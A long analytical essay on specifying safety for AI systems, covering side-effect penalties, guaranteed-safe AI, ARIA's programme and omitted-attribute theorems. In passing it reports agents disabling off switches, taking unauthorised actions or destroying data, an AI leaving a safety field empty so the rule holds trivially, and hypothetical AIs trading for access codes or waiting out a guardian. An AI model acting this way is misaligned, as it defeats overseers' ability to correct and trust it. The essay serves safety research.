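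In one small gridworld, the agent's shortest path to its goal involved pushing a box into a corner, where it would stay for good. On a scale from 0 for the harmful behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0, as did one with the simpler test. Relative reachability brought the score close to 1, even though the reward included no term for boxes or corners. But the researchers set the penalty's strength, β, by trying eight values and keeping the one that performed best on a hidden measure of what they wanted, so they had to know already what the harm was. The method also compared every pair of states and relied on a perfect simulator, so Krakovna and colleagues considered its exact form impractical beyond gridworlds.

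Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled up a related method called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action a for changing the agent's ability to pursue n other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after the action. The absolute value bars make gains count as well as losses, so acquiring power is also penalized.

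They tested agents in SafeLife, an environment that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). *SafeLife 1.0* called side effects a "large and unsolved problem". The environment's worlds have billions of possible states and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agents earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers separately measured damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward. A single auxiliary goal, generated automatically from 100,000 steps of random exploration, was enough to reduce this damage in all four tasks.

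In the easiest building task, the penalised agent did 27.8% as much damage as an unpenalised one. It did 63% as much in worlds with more green cells, where it also earned less reward, and about 75% as much in the removal task. When new cells appeared at random, it did 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

These results are evidence that an agent can avoid some harms that nobody specified, but they are far from a guarantee. A method that leaves between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage would be no use against extinction.

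### What newer work adds

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described such measures as limited to fairly simple environments, because they require a view of the whole state of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the idea to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting the penalty until the observed rate of violations matches a chosen rate. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reported over 99% fewer catastrophic failures when agents could estimate reversibility and roll back their mistakes, but only in two benchmark environments, where undoing a step is much easier than in a real setting such as a town.

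*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest to a proof about a combined set of safety properties. Its agent has five goals, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do the task. The impact goal extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of the world. Nayebi weights the goals so that success at the task can't make up for violating a safety goal.

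Nayebi proved that in a one-round game the best policy meets all four safety goals, and that if the agent learns the goals imperfectly, the probability of failure stays below a multiple of the error. A further theorem extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. But Nayebi also showed that an agent can accept correction and still do more harm than good. The proof that Nayebi's design is beneficial assumes a human who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, which is a strong assumption if people fail to recognise the danger.

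The same work contains a good argument for time limits. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever break the safety rules, but an efficient randomised procedure can certify safety over a fixed, finite period.

Ordinary language-model agents still cause many harms that their instructions don't mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the coding-agent incidents it examined.

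In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that frontier agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for. The researchers had selected tasks in which weaker agents caused harm, so the 37% is not an estimate for everyday work. In one task, the user wanted a script that merged two files and could be rerun without merging them twice. The agent's script emptied the second file. A generic rule to keep a restorable copy of every changed file would have prevented the loss. But the researchers needed a separate harm test for each task, because what counts as harmful behaviour depends on the task.

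Penalties reduce the harm such agents cause, but also make them less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for other teams, some of which were traps that harmed an absent team. A penalty reduced the harm rate among these traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. More than half of the harm remained even though the penalty targeted that specific harm, which should be easier than catching harms nobody has named.

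Reversibility is also harder to establish than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A public message fails the third condition once someone has read it, even if the agent then deletes it. In the paper's draft classification of 536 tools for AI agents, 203 did more than read information, and 115 of those fell into the least reversible class. Waghmare and Sufi don't think reversibility replaces limits on severity or domain-specific rules.

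### Freezing the world and undoing good work

Krakovna and colleagues built two other gridworlds to show how a side-effect penalty can itself cause harm. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible change, even though the agent didn't cause it. An agent with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The attainable utility penalty had the same fault. The problem went away when the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

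Dalrymple's status quo is a baseline of this safer kind. His design might still freeze the world by forcing it to match a forecast, and preventing that depends on the untested idea of Knightian uncertainty about people. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that had used the mathematics he proposes. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 plan thought that if the idea worked, a much smaller example should exist, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and intended to demonstrate one. In the comments on his 2023 list, Dalrymple gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

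The safer baseline can also go wrong, by leading an agent to undo its own work. In the second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that is carrying it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. With one version of relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

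In the town, the equivalent would be killing residents who would have died from dirty water but are still alive. Each survivor is a departure from the status quo, and killing them would reduce the penalty. Boundary preservation forbids this, so here one property corrects a fault in another. But boundary preservation wouldn't stop the system from dismantling the treatment plant after the last delivery on day 90.

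Krakovna and colleagues avoided the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline can fail to penalize damage the agent causes. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

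They also found that penalising only losses could leave the agent free to disable its off switch. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone, but such penalties can discourage useful improvements.

Even a sincere attempt to undo a mistake can hurt other people. Waghmare and Sufi restored files from saved copies after someone else had made later edits. This returned the files to their starting state but erased the later edits. A merging procedure kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping changes.

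### Harm after the deadline

A time-bounded objective gives no guarantee about what happens after the time limit. Because nothing after day 90 counts, a reservoir repair that fails on day 91 scores as well as one that lasts 50 years. It may even score better if it takes less work and so disturbs the status quo less. A system with no incentive to cause a flood could still patch the wall with weak cement, because it has no reason to prevent a flood in the fourth month.

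Dalrymple replies that people can change course each time the timer runs out, as long as the specification keeps most of them "physically and mentally intact". Kolly and Segerie give the example of a one-week time limit for the main policy and a one-minute limit for the narrow agents under it.

That works well for harms that people can notice and repair at the next renewal, but poorly for a slow poison or a disease with a long incubation period. It also makes the time limit depend on the other properties, because people can refuse a renewal only if they are alive, thinking for themselves and still in control of enough resources to manage without the system.

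Engineers could extend the penalty beyond the deadline by simulating what happens next, as Krakovna and colleagues did to catch delayed breakages. But the score would then depend on events after shutdown, giving the system an incentive to influence the period that the time limit was supposed to exclude. Engineers could instead require the world to meet certain conditions at shutdown, such as the reservoir wall being strong enough to last 50 years. Somebody would have to think of the wall, though, and that requirement would be specific to the waterworks.

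The timer also provides less protection as the period grows. In the 2022 plan, Dalrymple suggested that the limit for the top-level policy might be "some number of decades", chosen by weighing the dangers of lock-in against the time needed to solve alignment more fully. Over decades, an AI would have plenty of time to benefit from seizing power, so the cap and the status-quo penalty would have to provide most of the protection.

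A time limit on one system also doesn't stop other agents from planning past it. An AI with long-term goals could offer the water system spare pumps today in exchange for access codes the AI plans to use next year. The water system might accept, since nothing that happens next year affects its score.

A commenter on Dalrymple's list pointed out that an unfriendly AI could wait until a temporary guardian shut down, unless the guardian banned all powerful AI systems that people hadn't approved with a cryptographic key. Dalrymple confirmed that he had such a ban in mind. The ban adds a rule to the short list about which AI systems may run, and someone has to keep the keys safe and decide what to approve.

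## The case for writing safety properties for each deployment

People who favour deployment-specific properties expect every serious use of AI to need rules that no generic list would contain, such as a rule about the strength of the reservoir wall at a town's waterworks. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the right specification depends on the domain and the context. For a self-driving car, it might contain traffic rules and a ban on causing physical harm. For software, it might require that the program do its intended job and have no security holes. For an AI system that searches for new medicines, it might limit how harmful a proposed molecule can be.

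### A scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to produce a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The electricity-grid examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller runs unchecked. |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition. | A panel of engineers scores its decisions. |
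| 2 | A black-box AI interprets a rule in ordinary language. | An AI decides whether each action "keeps the grid safe". |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. | The frequency stays between two limits. |
| 4 | A logical formula relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. | "No hospital loses power", with a network that recognises hospitals. |
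| 5 | AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited. | AI drafts hundreds of rules and engineers check each one. |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive safety properties. | Engineers formalise every way the grid could seriously harm anyone. |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want, in all contexts. | The grid is a small part of a complete account of human wishes. |

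A frequency limit is at level 3. The level of a generic property depends on how its words get their meaning. "Cause no irreversible change" is at level 2 if an AI system reads the sentence and judges each case, and at level 4 if a neural network detects irreversible changes and a logical formula uses the result. It reaches level 6 only if people formally define irreversibility for everything that matters.

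The higher levels would provide more safety, but people can already write local properties, which are at level 3. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

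They also note that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers may be unable to define formally what it means for a car's software to recognise a pedestrian, but they can define a collision. That definition refers to a car and a road, so engineers can write it only once they know where the software will run.

### What the generic words leave open

A verifier works on the variables in a world model, and words such as "irreversible", "boundary" and "resource" mean nothing to it until someone says which variables count. Every real action is irreversible in some respect. A power station can't unburn its gas, and a circuit breaker wears a little each time it opens. A usable version of the reversibility rule might be:

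For every variable i in the set C, people can return xᵢ to within δᵢ of its earlier value, in time Tᵢ and at a cost of at most cᵢ.

The form of this rule is generic, but C, δ, T and c depend on the deployment. If C includes the gas in the pipeline, the rule forbids the controller from running a gas-fired power station, and if C is empty, the rule forbids nothing.

Limits on resources raise the same difficulty. A grid controller may direct 30,000 megawatts in normal operation, and a cap high enough to allow this would not constrain a household robot. What counts as a person's boundary can also depend on the deployment. Most people would not count a home's electricity supply as part of anyone's body, but they might if the resident depended on a ventilator.

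Defenders of generic properties can point to measures that don't explicitly require anyone to choose variables, but these still depend on how modellers define a state. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for the share of all possible states that it puts out of reach. Suppose a model records whether a light bulb and a large transformer are working or permanently broken, and everything else in it is reversible. Breaking the bulb puts half of all states out of reach, and so does destroying the transformer, so both acts get a penalty of 0.5. If the model omits the transformer, destroying it gets no penalty. To make the penalty reflect what people care about, someone who knows about power grids has to add weights or detail.

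### An electricity grid

A generic specification for the grid might read: "Cause no irreversible harm to people, and stay within your allotted resources." To give a verifier something to check, engineers could replace it with limits like these, whose figures are only illustrative:

- Frequency: 49.5 Hz ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5 Hz at every moment t.
- Line load: no line carries more than its rated power, even after any other single line fails.
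- Blackouts: the probability that more than 100,000 homes lose power for over an hour is at most 0.1% a year.

The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The line-load rule guards against another chain reaction. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, share a load of 120. Each carries 60, which is within its rating, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 120, and its protective equipment soon switches it off as well. The rule therefore limits the pair to 100 megawatts in total, a number nobody could derive from the word "irreversible".

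Once the three limits are in place, deleting the generic sentence would not change any of the verifier's proofs, but the sentence can still help the people who write the limits. For instance, the blackout limit allows the controller to cut off the same 50,000 homes every evening. An engineer who asks which harms to people would be irreversible may think of a patient on a ventilator in one of those homes and add a rule that protects the power supply to registered medical users. However, asking the question does not guarantee that the engineer will think of the patient.

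### Generic properties as templates

On a middle view, a generic property is a template that engineers complete for each deployment. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (2024) includes one such template, which limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been uninjured if the AI had done nothing. Engineers can apply it to many systems, but they first have to define "injured" in terms of their own world model.

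They also have to choose a baseline for each deployment. Doing nothing is a good baseline for a robot vacuum cleaner. But an idle grid controller would soon cause a blackout, so with that baseline the template would allow nearly every blackout, just as it allowed the spilled coffee on the winding road. A better baseline for a grid would be what the existing human operators would do.

Reversibility has a practical template too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller always does the right thing. If the next steps would leave the recoverable region, meaning the states from which the backup can do this, the backup takes over. "Stay recoverable" is a generic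 rule, but the recoverable region depends on the particular backup. On a power grid, it might be all states with enough reserve power to replace the largest generator.

Templates save work because engineers don't have to invent the form of each property, and they let auditors compare how different deployments filled in the same blank. They also give generic properties a role when local ones stop applying. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked "rulebook" and a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains when the car encounters a situation outside the planned scenarios. The core can be more general because it has to work when the designers' assumptions have failed.

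It is easy, however, to leave part of a safety property undefined. In their example of a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for navigation that ensures "no harm comes to humans". This describes the aim reasonably well, but a verifier couldn't check it. Somebody would have to decide whether the robot may hand a knife to a child or let a frail person stand up without help.

### How safety engineers find the properties

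Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written their safety requirements for particular systems. They start from hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the usual process into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, such as the aircraft, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. State what the system should do in that environment.
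3. Look for hazards, such as an autopilot pushing the nose down without a command.
4. Write safety requirements against them.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, which engineers call requirements validation.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Assemble the whole argument that the system is safe.

Engineers repeat the early steps because a remedy can create new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system may fail. A switch that disconnects an overloaded district from the grid protects the line but gives the controller a new way to cut off people's power.

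Aviation's record supports this emphasis on finding the right requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing, and very little on formal proof. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, and sometimes further back to the steps before it. Their plainest example is the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s fitted with MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. The engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

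Civil aviation already had a generic rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. The rule was sound and covered the faulty sensor, but someone still had to work out what a fault in that sensor could do on that aircraft. The crashes are also a problem for the local position, because the engineers were writing requirements for one well-understood type of machine and still missed a fatal hazard.

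Testing can't replace this analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that it would take about 115,000 years of operation to show by testing alone that a system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. They also describe hazard analysis as an inexact science that depends on assumptions about the environment, and they consider those assumptions among the hardest and most error-prone parts of the process.

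Bloomfield and Rushby complain that guaranteed-safe AI explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps: the description of the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall argument, which they regard as the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong. Their complaint applies even more to a generic list than to local properties, because hazards arise in a particular environment and a generic list doesn't specify one. For the same reason, the American aviation regulator certifies only whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. It also expects software to meet general quality standards, such as disciplined coding, but these supplement hazard analysis.

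Large general-purpose AI models fit this process badly because their makers don't know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign the first five steps to whoever develops each application. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), in which University of York researchers present a method for arguing that an AI system is safe, also requires sensitivity to context, even when the system is general-purpose. The university's guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues revised in July 2026, begins with the operating context.

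According to *1.1 Identifying hazards*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a team can't prove that it has found every hazard, but it should show sufficient confidence that it has done so for the operation it has defined. Checklists and structured brainstorming are often enough when a robot takes over well-understood tasks in a closed setting. Teams need more guidance for open settings and new behaviour, and the most worrying uses of AI tend to involve both.

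### ARIA's choice of applications

The Safeguarded AI programme put the local approach into practice. Dalrymple's original thesis set seven criteria for an early application:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from trivial to beyond present methods.
- Scientists already understand it and can measure what matters.
- Small differences in starting conditions don't swamp predictions.
- Users need high trust, and unreliability is holding back automation.
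- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Success could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- Existing methods provide a baseline for comparison.

His leading candidates included grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. These are sensible places to begin, but the criteria select fields in which experts already know much of what can go wrong. Failing to write specifications for these fields would be strong evidence against the approach, while succeeding would be weaker evidence that it could work for politics, persuasion or warfare, which would fail at least the second and third criteria.

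By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models before choosing the most promising uses. This gives some idea of how much work goes into a local world model and its specification.

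In late 2025, ARIA dropped its planned machine-learning track and moved the track's £18 million to proof tools. It later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying powerful AI that would be much safer than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be false.

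After taking over from Dalrymple as director, Ammann published a new thesis on 20 May 2026. She thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time on checking powerful AI through such "gatekeepers", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified, security-critical software, with proposals due by 31 October 2026. The programme is now backing eight such projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

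The move to cybersecurity shifts the programme towards properties that are comparatively easy to state for a given piece of software. ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the move isn't evidence that generic properties failed. But it postpones the test of whether people can write adequate specifications for large physical systems, which grids would have provided. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among later targets, and has left open whether to invite new applications in 2027, the year the programme ends.

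### One workflow, many guarantees

Critics say that guarantees for a few narrow applications would do little to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the workflow for producing these applications is general, even if each application may be narrow. Engineers could use the same modelling language, proof checker and review process for a power grid, a water supply and a railway. Once they have a world model and a specification for the grid, they can reuse both when a better AI controller becomes available.

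She adds that narrow guarantees can have wide effects, because a hostile person or a rogue AI could do less damage in a world with verified software, secure hardware and protected power and water systems. On this argument, local properties reduce the number of ways to cause a catastrophe, even if they don't describe every catastrophe.

The reply is convincing about proof tools but less so about specifications. Engineers following a general workflow know to look for hazards but not what the hazards are, so each new field needs its own experts and perhaps another 80 interviews. AI assistants could speed this up by suggesting counterexamples and pointing out gaps, as Ammann expects. She also accepts that the method suits few problems that depend on the choices of individual people, and she considers a formal safety specification for chatbots intractable because natural language is so open. These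 limits exclude many current uses of AI.

### A proof that covers every possible action

A local guarantee can hold without any assumptions about the AI model's goals or abilities. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved such a guarantee for agentic frameworks, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file. They treated the model as a source of arbitrary actions and required the framework to enforce its policy whatever action came next.

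Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its assigned workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. They proved that the framework never lets through an action that breaks these rules, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses through the interface. A more capable model therefore can't get a forbidden action through by planning better.

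The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface, so a flaw in the operating system could let the agent bypass it. The proof checker and the compiler must work correctly. The policy must also express what people want, which the proof can't establish. If the approved list includes an email tool, for instance, this policy lets the agent send any email. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from the method's scope because detecting them requires interpreting the model's words.

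The strength of the guarantee depends largely on which actions the framework's developer chooses to offer. A short list of specific actions gives a strong guarantee, but adding an action that runs any command on the computer makes it nearly worthless, since the proof then shows only that the agent runs commands. The protection from a seemingly generic boundary rule like "stay inside the workspace" also depends on which files the developer puts there.

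An experiment by Moon and Varshney also shows a weakness in templates. They had AI models write the formal specification and the proof by filling in a general safety template. One test used an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, and its sensitive operations did not match the template's fields. When the AI could see the agent's source code, it identified the mismatch and left the relevant field empty. The safety rule then applied to nothing, which made it trivially true. The specification still passed all three quality checks, and the proof checker accepted it.

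The AI did better when it could not see the code, matching the agent's operations to the nearest fields in the template. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen. This would catch a blank left empty, but not one filled with the wrong thing.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software projects to use formal methods. Ammann notes that verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But proofs became much harder to write as systems grew. AI systems now write very long machine-checked proofs, and even a small research team can benefit. In Moon and Varshney's runs, AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the checker took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

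Suppose a project needs 20 days of expert work to choose its specification and 80 days to prove that the system meets it. If AI cuts the proof to two days, choosing the specification still takes 20 days, but its share of the work rises from 20% to about 91%.

This change weakens one argument for a short generic list, that reusing the same properties saves verification work, because proving a new set for each deployment now takes little effort. It also makes it more practical to verify long, comprehensive specifications that were once infeasible to check. Deciding which properties to prove is still difficult. A generic list that covered every catastrophe would save more of that work than before, but one that only seemed to cover them would help people produce impressive proofs of the wrong properties much faster.

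Ammann's programme has responded by funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases in a specification. It also funds research on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable. A grid operator may know how to prevent a blackout, but engineering expertise can't determine which district should lose power first.

### Local guarantees and global safety

The main weakness of this position is that systems that are each safe in their own deployment may not be safe together. Each guarantee has the form "if the environment meets assumption A, the system has property G". Another system can make A false while still satisfying its own safety properties.

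Suppose the grid controller's model assumes that demand never rises by more than 500 megawatts in a minute. A second AI system manages car charging and has been proven to have every car ready by seven in the morning without overloading any household circuit. At midnight the price of electricity falls, and the charging system starts charging 200,000 cars at 7 kilowatts each. Demand jumps by 1,400 megawatts and the grid's frequency drops below its limit. Both proofs are correct within their own models.

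Engineers could limit how quickly the charging system raises demand, but first somebody has to notice that the two systems interact. Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems can fail because their boundaries were drawn too narrowly. Dalrymple anticipated this problem in the original thesis and called for models that engineers can join across domains, so that a model of a lockdown, for example, would change the demand in a model of the grid. Joining models is much easier for two systems known to interact than for thousands of systems from different companies, some of which keep their designs secret.

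Even without such interactions, the risk grows with the number of deployments. If 10,000 deployments are each proven to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is at most 1%. These guarantees also don't limit harm that adds up across deployments even when each one follows its rules, and they don't restrain AI systems whose owners never sought a guarantee.

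Someone therefore has to write properties for the whole collection of systems. Those properties would have to cover the whole world, which is far too open an environment for the hazard analysis that makes local specifications trustworthy, so engineers would need something like the generic properties they had hoped to do without.

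## The case that any short list leaves fatal gaps

If systems that are each safe on their own must also satisfy global properties, it matters whether those properties can be stated briefly. Some critics think they can't. In a 2024 online exchange about guaranteed-safe AI, one argued that an adequate safety specification would be about as hard to find as a specification of human values, which a short list is meant to make unnecessary. Dalrymple disagrees. The first problem in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* is that value is fragile and hard to specify, but he expects the absence of catastrophe to be easier to specify.

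### Is safety easier to specify than value?

A full account of human values would need a list of everything people care about and exchange rates for trading one thing against another. A safety specification can leave out the exchange rates, such as how many parks are worth one hospital, as long as it keeps each essential thing above some minimum. It can also leave out anything whose loss would not be a catastrophe. To that extent, Dalrymple is right that specifying safety is a smaller task.

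But the list of essentials could still be long, and missing even one may be fatal. Air, food and freedom from violence are easy to think of. People's ability to notice a mistake and change course is harder to define. So is the difference between an influence that changes someone's ideas and one that drives them insane, which was the critic's main example.

The critic also doubted that there is any simple quantity whose reduction always makes things safer. If a water system has to use less electricity, for instance, it may run its disinfecting lamps for fewer hours. The critic accepted that taking some reductions to an extreme would guarantee safety, but expected that the system would then do nothing useful.

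Adding a safety property can raise the risk of catastrophe, even though it never makes strict coverage harder to achieve, because it can forbid the plan a system would have chosen and leave it with a worse one. Suppose a system can choose between two safe plans and a third with a 5% chance of a catastrophe that no listed property excludes. It prefers the safe plans, but one needs a lot of land and the other a lot of power. If engineers add limits on land and power that rule out both, only the third plan remains. The risk has then risen from zero to 5%, although the limits have made no new catastrophe possible.

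The same critic argued that a specification loose enough to let a system help in ways nobody had considered will also let it do harm in such ways. A defender of guaranteed-safe AI suggested penalising plans that fix more facts about the future than the task requires, so that a system can't lock the world into one path. The critic replied that the specification doesn't capture everything people care about, so they want many of the facts it leaves out to stay fixed.

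### What happens to whatever the list omits

The closest formal result concerns objectives that leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an AI system that pursues only some of the things its user cares about. They assumed that:

- The user cares about L attributes of the world, and the user's utility U rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute.
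- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The system's objective depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes.
- U, C and the objective are continuous, and the system keeps going until its score approaches the highest achievable value.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the system's objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve the score, so the state could not have been final.

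The minimum may be tolerable, so this alone doesn't imply a disaster. The second theorem says that optimisation eventually brings utility down to any given level or below, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds, because each further gain in a listed attribute is worth less while the sacrifice needed to get it is worth more.

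Suppose a town divides 90 units of money among health care, water and flood defences. Its welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one of them helps less than the last. The AI system's objective is the same sum, except that it leaves out the amount for flood defences.

| Stage | Health care | Water | Flood defences | System's score | Town's welfare |
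|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 50 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Midway | 30 | 30 | 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| End | 45 | 45 | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

At first the system does some good, because the town was spending too much on flood defences, so a trial that ended midway would look like a success. After that, the score keeps rising while welfare falls. The final harm depends on what zero flood defence means for the town. If it means wet cellars, the town has lost some comfort, but if the next storm would drown everyone, the square roots badly understate the loss.

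Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but give it only two of the four to maximise. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves the designers worse off than when it started.

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. If flood defences used nothing that the water supply needed, the system would gain nothing by dismantling them. This makes the theorem less relevant to small systems, and the paper's NeurIPS review raised the question of how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The assumption is more plausible for a system powerful enough to compete with people for land, energy and materials across the planet.

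*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) extends the result, arguing that under strong optimisation the developer's utility can fall without bound as the system's score rises, and that this is plausibly the default. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among those who would reduce the danger by limiting how hard a system optimises. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of the worry, saying that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a system is good at planning.

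*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws a parallel between this problem and one economists study in contracts. Contracts are often incomplete because people make mistakes, can't enforce some terms, or find it too much work to think through and write down every contingency. Courts and custom fill many of these gaps, but a verifier checks only what is in the specification.

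### When the specification can be satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues have a reply in a footnote. They don't allow a specification to contain an unbounded measure of how good the world is, because a system should be able to satisfy the specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise. The theorem assumes an objective that always rewards more, so it doesn't apply directly to such a specification. If the town's specification requires at least 30 units each for health care and water, the midway allocation satisfies it, and taking money from flood defences brings no further benefit.

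However, suppose the system also has the task of supplying as much water as possible while keeping both protected attributes at 30 or more. The best plan gives health care 30, water 60 and flood defences nothing. It passes verification because both protected amounts meet their minimums. The argument in the proof still applies, since moving money from flood defences to water improves the task score and breaks no rule. Health care falls to exactly 30 for the same reason, so the town needs to have chosen that minimum carefully.

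The reply holds if the task is also bounded and leaves some slack. If the job is to supply 40 units of water, the system can finish it while keeping 30 units in health care and 20 in flood defences. Dalrymple's design bounds the task in this way and also caps the reward for greater certainty of success. But if the job requires 60 units of water, there is no slack, and flood defences get nothing, however modest the system's motives are. The most ambitious task in the literature, protecting the world from other people's AI, could use up a lot of slack.

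Even when slack exists, the specification doesn't require the system to leave the last 20 units alone. That takes a further property, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis supports a generic one, keeping side effects small. They proved that under a strict version, where the system holds every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in its score is an equal gain for the user, provided its objective values the other attributes as the user does. Nobody has to name flood defences for this to protect them, but in the town it would freeze them at 50 and prevent even the worthwhile move to 30 each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider it difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

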